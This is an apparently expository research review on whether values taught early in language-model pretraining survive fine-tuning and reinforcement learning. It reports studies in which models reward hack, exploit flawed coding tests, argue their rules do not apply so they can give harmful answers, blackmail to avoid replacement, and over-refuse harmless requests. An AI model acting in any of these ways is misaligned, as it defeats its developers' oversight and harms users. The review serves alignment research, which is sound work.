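In one of the resulting questions, a town wants more households to compost food scraps. The wrong options are to enrol everyone automatically, give each household a free gift before asking, or shame households whose neighbours already take part. The right option is to present the evidence and let people decide. No option mentions manipulation, so having learned only to avoid certain words would not help a model much. The early version's lead on the hard questions therefore probably reflects more than vocabulary.

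Another experiment tested whether the finished assistant would use a principle that it had learned in pretraining but not seen in post-training. The reflections and the post-training answers both cite numbered articles of the constitution. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it, then asked questions that would normally call for it. On average, the early version cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training. It cited four of the five at least sometimes but never cited the fifth, which had rarely appeared in pretraining. The ordinary model, which had no reflections, never cited a missing article.

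The citations must have come from pretraining, but the ordinary model was bound to score zero because its training data didn't cover those articles. Citing a principle is also easier than following it. Baines and colleagues trained a trading model that kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it. A stricter test would check whether the early version chooses well on questions about the missing articles. At about 19 constitution questions per article, the five articles would provide nearly 100 questions.

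### Trying to remove the value

Minder and colleagues tested how well the values withstand unrelated training by training each finished model on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text. Values weakened in all the models, but the early-trained ones still did best on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Refusals were much less durable. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples from post-training into the chemistry text brought compliance back to about 2% and restored most of what the models had lost on values.

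Some of the apparent damage to values was a failure to follow the answer format. After the chemistry training, the models tended to begin a sentence instead of answering with a letter, and the early version scored only 40% on the constitution questions. It scored about 56% when the researchers supplied the opening of the answer and left it to name an option. It had scored 66.7% before the chemistry training, so the real loss was probably closer to 10 points than 27, although the two prompts are not strictly comparable.

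Even a loss of 10 points is large, because it is about as big as the early version's original lead. After the chemistry text, the early version scored roughly what the ordinary model had scored before that text, but it stayed ahead because the ordinary model got worse too. The value is therefore more durable than refusal, but far from permanent.

Chemistry text also doesn't push against honesty or fairness, so this experiment measures forgetting. Training that opposes a value can do far more damage. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, fewer than 100,000 tokens of profit-favouring examples overturned the charter, despite 190 million tokens of documents about it. Without those examples, the model kept to the charter even when doing so became more expensive. The model trained on them kept some of the motive to follow the charter, but followed it much less often as the price rose.

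Those documents came after pretraining, and nobody appears to have tried the same thing on a model trained on values from the start. There is some reason to expect that such a model's values would last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' finding that additional fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. But this finding compares pretraining with fine-tuning, so values taught in the last tenth of pretraining might last just as long as values taught at the beginning.

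Researchers could test this directly, since Minder and colleagues have released their models. They would give the late version extra value training until its score, S, matched the early version's. They would then fine-tune both models, and the ordinary one, on growing numbers of examples that reward mildly dishonest answers. For each of the two trained models, the durability of the value would be the number of examples, d, at which

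S(d) − S₀(d) = ½ [S(0) − S₀(0)]

Here S₀ is the ordinary model's score after the same fine-tuning, so d is the number of examples needed to halve the trained model's lead. If values trained early are deeper, meaning harder to remove, d should be larger for the early version. If d is about the same for both versions, training early made the value stronger at first but no harder to remove.

### A value that appears only after post-training

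At the end of pretraining, the early version led the ordinary model by less than 3 points on the constitution questions. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up 23% of the time (p = 0.23). Their scores had also been close at every earlier checkpoint. On the dilemmas, the early version made fewer risky choices at every checkpoint, but the average difference was only 3.9 points.

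Most of the advantage appeared during post-training, and Minder and colleagues investigated what this depended on. They post-trained the models on the same requests with two sets of answers. One set came from the original datasets. The other was rewritten to match the character in the reflections, with the same first-person voice and the same principles. Let E be the share of safe choices the early version makes in the dilemmas, and O the share the ordinary model makes. The extra benefit of matching for the early version is

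B = (E_matched − E_original) − (O_matched − O_original)

If matched answers simply taught better values, they would help both models equally and B would be zero. B was clearly positive on the dilemmas, but much smaller for the constitution questions and for resistance to jailbreaks. The version that received reflections only at the end of pretraining gained no more from matching than the ordinary model did.

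Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, because post-training attaches the assistant to a character the model learned earlier. The binding seems to depend on the match between the answers and the reflections. A special marker came before every reflection in pretraining, but opening the assistant's turn with the same marker in post-training made little difference.

Whether a value of this kind counts as instilled early is debatable, because the model's tendency to choose according to the constitution was barely detectable at the end of pretraining. On a strict definition of "instilled", post-training instilled the value, and the early text only made post-training more effective.

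However, the test may have missed a value that was already there. A pretrained model can continue text by many kinds of author, and the early version had learned the constitution's principles as the views of one of them. The researchers asked it the questions in plain text, without the marker that introduces that author. Repeating the test with the marker before the answer would help settle this. If the early version then chose well, that author already had the value, and post-training only made that author the assistant. If it still chose no better than the ordinary model, pretraining had done little more than make it readier to learn the value.

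Two findings suggest that pretraining supplies some of the content. First, the early version still cited articles missing from post-training. Second, when the share of safety examples in post-training was varied from 0% to 60%, the early-trained models stayed ahead on values at every level, including 0%, while resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply with the first few per cent and then levelled off. But even the answers to harmless requests were written to fit the constitution, so this experiment never removed the match between post-training and the constitution.

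Early text about values can help even if it isn't written in an assistant's own voice. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* contained no reflections in that voice, yet much of their effect lasted through post-training. The same was true of documents given late.

If one developer controls both stages, it may not matter much which one produced the value. It matters more when one company releases a pretrained model and another turns it into an assistant. If the second company trains on ordinary answers, the value may never appear, however much value text the first company used.

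The delay also limits what these results can show about premise 1, that a value requires its concept. The disposition became clear only after pretraining, when the model already had whatever moral concepts it would get from its text, so the early advantage is compatible with premise 1. The first reflections may have taught the model little more than a voice and a habit of commenting, which gained moral content as the concepts formed. Starting early would still have helped in that case, but the results would not show that a model can hold a value before it understands it.

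*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) similarly suggests that a model may learn characters in pretraining, that a few steps of fine-tuning may draw one of them out only shallowly, and that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits may then entrench it. In the paper's experiments, this reinforcement learning made models harder to steer towards harmful characters. If this account is right, how deeply a model holds a value depends at least as much on the last stage of training as on the first.

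### Realistic tests after reasoning training

Most of the evidence that early values carry over to unfamiliar situations comes from multiple-choice questions. The main negative result comes from more realistic tests. In March 2026, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems face a choice and act well. These documents came from the dataset made for *Alignment Pretraining*. The researchers trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that act badly, and gave a third copy neither set.

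All three copies then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions. This stage included no safety training, so that any remaining difference in values would come from the documents. The researchers tested the copies in three ways:

| Type of test | Example | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action | Copies ranked as expected, with small differences |
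| Chat | Deceptive replies in difficult conversations taken from real use | Good and bad documents gave similar results on five of seven tests |
| Agent tasks | Secretly breaking rules, or cheating on impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

In the two exceptions among the chat tests, the copy that had read about good behaviour was less likely to blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. Both copies did at least as well on every chat test as the one that had read neither kind of document. Korbak and colleagues suggest that any documents on the subject may have made alignment more salient to the model, whether the AI systems in them behaved well or badly. If so, the documents strengthened the model's concept of alignment without attaching the intended value to it.

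This value looks shallow in the third sense, since it appears in situations close to the training documents and fades in unfamiliar ones. The same could be true of the models Minder and colleagues trained. Their dilemmas were further from the training text than OpenAI's multiple-choice questions, but they still offered two written actions. The researchers compared the probabilities of the options because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. Nobody knows whether the early version would behave better than the late one as an agent with a real task.

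However, this result is limited evidence about early training, because the researchers inserted the documents only after pretraining. They also used only one kind of data, fictional scenarios about AI systems, and did not try examples of good conduct by the model itself or an explanation of the principles it should follow. They leave earlier insertion as a question for further research and say it might be better at producing values that last through reinforcement learning.

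The persona-binding experiments suggest that OpenAI's documents may have failed because nothing in post-training built on them. OpenAI's post-training consisted of maths, code and reasoning, which did nothing to connect the model to the well-behaved AI systems in the documents. In the reflection experiment, even text given from the first token had little effect on the model's responses to the dilemmas without matching post-training. But the documents also came late and may have been the wrong kind of text, and OpenAI's experiment can't separate these explanations.

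Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that late insertion isn't always the problem. In the study, training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a broader held-out assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve behaviour, although these texts looked nothing like the tests. Baines and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such effects can persist through later reinforcement learning. If documents added after pretraining can have broad and lasting effects in one company's models, timing alone probably doesn't explain why such documents failed in another company's models.

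### When training rewards the opposite

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for breaking its own rules is a harsher test of its values than training on maths or chemistry. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, which included rules against causing harm and gaming an evaluation. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking one of these rules, either by answering harmful requests that came in a particular format or by exploiting flawed tests in coding tasks.

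Training on the constitution slowed the first violation but didn't prevent it. Halfway through, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers just as slowly, so the delay didn't come from valuing harmlessness in particular.

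The models still represented their rules and could discuss them, but the rules no longer determined their behavior. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply to the request, compared with 34% for the original model. A test that asks a model about its principles would miss this kind of shallowness.

Some effects did survive. After learning to exploit flawed coding tests, the models trained on the constitution still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, which were unlike anything in that training. After the training on harmful requests, their lying increased only slightly, and less than the original model's did. A value may therefore stop guiding behaviour where training opposes it but still guide behaviour elsewhere. If so, researchers who tested only the rewarded behaviour would wrongly conclude that the value was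 gone, while tests on unfamiliar situations would still detect it.

Reinforcement learning can weaken a value even when it doesn't reward breaking that value. Baines and colleagues saw this with the practice examples that fitted both motives equally well. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the earlier charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning on the same task, without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8%.

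*Shallow Beliefs* gives another reason to distrust tests done before reinforcement learning. Its model seemed to fully accept that reward hacking is a service to developers. The model stated this belief when asked directly, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own exploits. But the belief did not protect the model from misalignment once reinforcement learning had taught it to reward hack. Its misalignment scores then ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

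The same method worked when the documents added a new association instead of replacing an old one. In another set of documents, models that reward hack judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't make. After reinforcement learning taught the model to reward hack, it used this kind of moral reasoning much more often. The researchers conclude that documents at this scale can create associations that last through later training, but don't easily override those from pretraining.

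This distinction could favour an early start. At the beginning of pretraining, for example, a model does not associate AI systems with deceit, so value text would have nothing to override. But the ordinary text that follows could build that association and weaken what the model learned from the value text. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the value text continues alongside the ordinary text, as it did in the reflection experiment, or stops after the first few billion tokens.

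None of these experiments applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on value text from the first token. Minder and colleagues say it is an open question whether persona binding would survive it. Their released models would allow a first test, if models with 3 billion parameters can learn enough from reinforcement learning on maths and code. Researchers could give the early, late and ordinary versions the same post-training, then the same reinforcement learning, and repeat the dilemmas at intervals. They would also need to have the models write their own answers to the dilemmas, since an advantage confined to choosing between two given options could disappear as it did at OpenAI.

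## Does early training fix crude stand-ins for the intended values?

Teaching values early does damage if a model learns "avoid harm" as "avoid certain words" and the habit survives all later training. Neural networks tend to learn simple features first, and early data can have lasting effects on them. But there is much less evidence that learning a crude version of a value early stops a language model from learning a better one later.

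### How a crude rule could block a better one

Suppose a developer adds texts to pretraining in which an assistant declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones. As a simplification, suppose the model predicts that the assistant will decline with probability

p = σ(u · w + v · h + k)

Here w is 1 if the request contains a word from a short list, such as "deceive" or "steal", and h is 1 if the request is harmful. Otherwise each is 0. The weights u and v set how much the model relies on w and h respectively, and k is a constant. Gradient descent raises v in proportion to the sum of (1 − p) over the harmful requests, which is the model's total error on them.

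Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests, 950 of which contain a listed word. At first the model guesses, so p is 0.5 and the push on v is 500. But the model can detect words long before it can detect harm, so it learns the word rule first. Once it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 when a listed word is present, and only 0.05 when a harmful request contains none, the push on v is

950 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.95 = 57

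The pressure to use the concept of harm has fallen by almost 90%. The same errors also scale the adjustments to earlier layers, so the pressure to build the concept falls too. This resembles Hubinger's point that each improvement to a proxy brings a smaller gain than the last.

However, 47.5 of the remaining 57 comes from the 50 requests where the word rule fails. Without those requests, the push would be about 10. So whether the crude rule blocks the better one depends mostly on how often the training text contains cases that separate them:

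| | Contains a listed word | Contains no listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A: "Help me deceive a buyer about flood damage." | B: "Write an advert for my flooded car that mentions only its one careful owner." |
| Harmless | C: "How can I tell if a seller is trying to deceive me?" | D: "Write an advert for my bicycle." |

The word rule gives the right answer for A and D and the wrong one for B and C. Requests like C also help indirectly by lowering the weight on the word. This brings back some of the error on requests like A, which strengthens the push on v.

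The same four kinds of request can reveal which rule a trained model follows. If A, B, C and D stand for the share of each kind that the model refuses, then

effect of the word = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]

effect of the harm = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

A model that follows only the word list scores 1 and 0, and a model that refuses exactly the harmful requests scores 0 and 1. Nobody appears to have compared early-trained and late-trained models in this way, so the evidence on proxies comes from less direct experiments.

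### Simple features and damaged starts

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a row of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The networks learned the easy property almost at once and the hard one much more slowly, but eventually reported both perfectly on new inputs.

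The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the networks' activations each property explained. The easy property explained far more, and its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were improving fastest on the hard one. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the researchers also counted the intermediate patterns that a network might use to work out the hard property. The easy property's larger share is therefore due partly to learning order and partly to the variety of ways to compute a hard property.

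This is good evidence that an early, simple feature can stay prominent, but not that it blocks a better one, since the networks learned the hard property perfectly. They also had a separate output for each property, so getting the easy one right did nothing to reduce the error on the hard one. Blocking could occur in the word-list example, because both features affect the same output.

The experiment also shows why researchers should be cautious when they look inside models. In one of these networks, the two main directions of variation showed only the easy property, although the network computed both. So a researcher who found strong detectors for words like "deceive" in an early-trained model could not conclude that it had no concept of deception. Lampinen and colleagues add that the architecture, the training algorithm and the task can shift or even reverse these biases.

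An older experiment found lasting harm from bad early data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to classify small photographs that were blurred at first, then gave every network 160 more passes through the sharp images. If the blur lasted longer than about the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Forty passes of blur did the most harm when they began around pass 30, and little or none when they came much later.

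They attribute this to changes in how strongly the network's output depends on each of its connections. This dependence rose rapidly early in training and then declined, after which the network no longer shifted processing between layers. A network that had learned from blurred images relied mostly on its top layer, and continued to do so if the sharp images came too late.

Achille and colleagues also found that replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. The network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but from blurred images it learns, falsely, that photographs have no fine detail. By analogy, a misleading early lesson about honesty could be worse than none. But networks first trained on upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered almost completely once these were corrected.

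Crude value text seems closer to shuffled labels than to blur. Blur removed detail from every image the network saw. In the reflection experiment by Minder and colleagues, value text made up only about 0.5% of the training data, and the rest kept all its detail. A model trained this way can still learn from ordinary stories to distinguish lies, mistakes and half-truths. It may be wrong about which of these the assistant avoids, but that mistake looks easier to correct. This is only an analogy with small image classifiers, though, and a wrong response could still become established for other reasons.

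### Early data in language models

Newer work finds a related effect in language models. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term primacy bias for the extent to which early data makes later data harder to learn. They measure it as

Δ = loss on the later data (other data first) − loss on the later data (same data first)

once performance has stopped improving. They pretrained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model read either English or one of four alternatives: computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. For the second half, every model read mostly English. At all three sizes, the models that began with something else ended with a clearly higher loss on English.

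Part of this gap may simply be because the models that began with English read it in both halves, so they saw about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng answer that each half was largely long enough for learning to level off, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Starting with the other data also helped, generally lowering the average loss across both kinds of text.

Their experiments with image classifiers show the role of size more clearly. They first trained networks on images with random labels and then mostly on the real task. Small networks had enough capacity to learn the real task but remained worse at it than networks of the same size that had started with it. The gap almost disappeared in the largest networks. The small networks also reused more of the units that had been most active on the random labels, while the large ones could learn the real task with other units.

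If the same holds for values, a small model would be more likely to keep a crude early rule, because it has less spare capacity for a better one. Experiments on early value training mostly use small models, so they might overstate the danger for large ones. However, what matters is size relative to the amount of training data. Harwani and Zheng gave their larger language models more data as well, and the gap remained. Being larger also doesn't help in every respect, since Achille and colleagues found that adding layers increased the harm from early blur.

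As a remedy, Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of the training steps with English examples that the model would otherwise have seen only later. At 1 billion parameters, this lowered the final English loss for every kind of early data they tried, although these models again trained on more English in total. A developer could similarly mix a few misleading truths into the earliest lessons about honesty. The model might not understand these examples yet, but they would keep producing errors that the word rule can't remove.

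Studies of speech models disagree about whether the earliest training matters more. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained models on speech addressed to children, varying when training on a second language began and when training on the first stopped. They tested how well the models told speech sounds apart and found no clear sign of a critical period. Models that started the second language later even tended to do better in that language.

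*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models whose training on a first language stopped abruptly. The early exposure could leave lasting structure inside a model even where it left no measurable skill. A test of behaviour might therefore miss the effect of early value training. But such hidden structure isn't necessarily harmful, since in these models later learning could build on it.

### Memorised moral statements

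The experiment closest to early value training is in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*. Reblitz-Richardson took a very early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, from step 1,000, when the model had only just begun to separate morally loaded words from neutral ones, and fine-tuned it separately on three collections of text. The first repeated short moral statements built from a few templates, such as "Stealing is wrong". The second consisted of fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, and the third was neutral text by Darwin.

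Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The robustness score is the amount of noise, relative to the size of the activations, that a moral probe withstood before it failed.

| Training text | Size | Loss at start and end | Best probe accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral statements | 500,000 tokens | 5.5 → 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| Stories | 247,000 tokens | 4.3 → 4.0 | 0.74 | 1.75 or 1.87 |
| Neutral text | 420,000 tokens | 5.0 → 4.4 | 0.75 | 1.75 or 1.87 |

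A loss of 1.0 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 0.37, compared with about 0.02 for the stories, so it had evidently memorised the templates. The probe still separated moral sentences from neutral ones equally well in all three cases, but it took less noise to make it fail after training on the moral statements. The paper gives the two higher robustness scores without saying which belongs to the stories.

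This fits the mechanism in the worked example. A model that can predict "is wrong" from the template makes few errors, so further training does little to make it represent what stealing and cheating have in common. A story about a thief is harder to predict, so the model may need to represent more of what is happening in it.

The effect is small, though. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the gap between stories and statements at 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The interval barely excludes zero, and it comes from a single fine-tuning run on each text. The gap looked about three times as large in the first analysis, which didn't correct for the fact that the statements had also shrunk the model's activations, and smaller activations exaggerate the effect of noise.

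The experiment also doesn't show that starting early caused the problem. All three runs began at step 1,000, and the same statements might weaken the representation just as much if training on them began at step 36,000. The neutral text had no moral lesson, yet it left the moral representation more robust than the moral statements did. This suggests that repetition caused the problem, rather than teaching morality too soon. Repeated neutral statements, such as "Copper is a metal", would be a useful control.

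Reblitz-Richardson also did not measure behaviour. A less robust representation is not the same as a proxy, and a model might use it perfectly well as long as nobody adds noise. The fine-tuning changed only small add-on matrices in part of the network, whereas pretraining changes the whole network. No ordinary pretraining followed, so it is unknown whether the weakness would persist. The most practical lesson is that early value text should vary. Minder and colleagues' reflections each commented on a different document, so a model could not predict them by memorising a few templates.

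### How early concepts change later

If a model begins with a crude concept, later training may improve it. Researchers can track this with persona vectors, the directions that strengthen or weaken a character trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the vectors from each checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B with those from the end of pretraining. The cosine similarity was only about 0.3 for the earliest usable vectors, then rose steadily, with the largest changes early in training.

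A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The two directions are clearly related, since unrelated ones would have a cosine close to 0. This overlap helps explain why early vectors can steer a finished assistant. Adding an early vector of length 1 moves the activations 0.3 along the final direction, so it should have some effect. Later vectors should generally have a larger effect, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found.

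The content of the traits changed too. The researchers had another model label the text behind the "evil" vectors by motive. Harm done for pleasure became more common early in pretraining, while harm done out of wounded pride or for an ideal stayed rare. For sycophancy, replies that avoid mentioning what is wrong with a user's view became steadily less common. The growth in harm done for pleasure also appeared in Apertus-8B, but the decline in evasive replies did not.

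Some of this drift may come from the method. The researchers extracted each checkpoint's vector from text that the checkpoint itself wrote, so a change in how well the model writes could change the vector even if the underlying concept stayed the same.

If the drift is real, a value that training has tied to the early direction could weaken without anyone training against it. Suppose the model's aversion to harm responds only to that direction. When the final concept of harm becomes active, the aversion would respond to only about 30% of the change. But neighbouring checkpoints had very similar vectors, so the aversion could shift with the concept in small steps, provided that something in the training data kept correcting it.

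There is more detailed evidence of refinement for grammar. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders, which are networks that describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. This lets researchers see which features appear, persist or vanish. They studied three models with about 1 billion parameters as these learned to match verbs to their subjects. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt the choice of the correct verb, and then divided the total effect between the checkpoints:

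share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints

The table shows some of the features from Pythia 1B.

| What activates the feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
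| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, the model relied on detectors for particular words and fragments, and later it relied more on detectors for whole classes of words. This shift continued long after the model's accuracy levelled off at around 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, detectors for single languages similarly gave way to ones that worked across several. But the first model's crude detector for "woman" still mattered at the end of training.

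These results count against the idea that an early word detector must block a more abstract one. But they concern grammar, and a person had to interpret each feature by reading the text that activated it most. Grammar is also an easy case because almost every sentence requires the model to match a verb to its subject, so a detector for "-ans" keeps causing errors until something better replaces it. Grammar is like a version of the worked example in which requests like B and C are very common.

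Ordinary text still tests a model's concept of deception, though less often, because a story continues differently after a lie than after an honest mistake. But it hardly tests the assistant's disposition. If the assistant has learned only to avoid the word "deceive", predicting a novel about a swindler won't expose the flaw, because the assistant isn't in the novel. The concept can therefore keep improving after training on the value text ends, while the value stays the same.

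A proxy is therefore most likely to last when developers teach a value early and then stop, and less likely to last when the value text continues and includes cases that the crude rule gets wrong. In the reflection experiment, the early version's reflections continued to the end of pretraining, which may be one reason it kept its lead on questions from which the researchers had removed telltale phrases.

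### Over-refusal as a test

A model that has learned to avoid certain words is likely to refuse harmless requests that contain them, such as a buyer's question about how to spot a deceptive seller. Researchers call this over-refusal. If early training makes this word rule persist, models that start safety training early should over-refuse more often than models that start it later.

Sam and colleagues found that, under ordinary sampling, models given safety data from the start of pretraining or from 20% of the way through complied with everyday requests slightly more often than models given it later. The requests came from a dataset called Alpaca, and another model judged whether each reply was helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. The result counts against the researchers' own suggestion that safety data at the very start may leave a model with shallow rules.

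The results were more mixed under their safety-aware decoding, which relies on the warning marker. Models that started earlier refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that an early start makes the warnings more reliable, which could explain the better answers but not the extra refusals.

However, Alpaca is a weak test for proxies because it consists of general instructions. Few contain the words that a crude rule would avoid, so most are like request D in the table, which a word rule handles correctly. The models with earlier starts had also seen more safety data in total.

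Minder and colleagues used two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless requests that look harmful. The versions of their small model with different kinds of reflections refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of these requests. They also tested SafeLM, an earlier model trained on safety data from the start of pretraining, which refused 33.2%. Its safety data included the kinds of rewritten web pages and refusals that Sam and colleagues later borrowed. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better than the versions with reflections but had the lowest score on the constitution questions.

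A crude rule would produce that combination, since a model can resist many attacks by refusing anything that looks dangerous. But the habit did not come from pretraining alone. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained base, over-refusal fell by nearly half, to 17.3%, close to the rate of their own models. That drop should not have happened if early safety data had permanently fixed a habit of refusing alarming words.

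But attack success also rose, so the model refused fewer of the requests it should have refused. A better grasp of harm would have reduced mistaken refusals without making attacks easier. The new post-training evidently made the model less likely to refuse, but the model may still have been sorting requests by the same crude cues. The advert for the flooded car would test this better because it contains no alarming words. Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench measures whether a model helps with harmful requests that look harmless.
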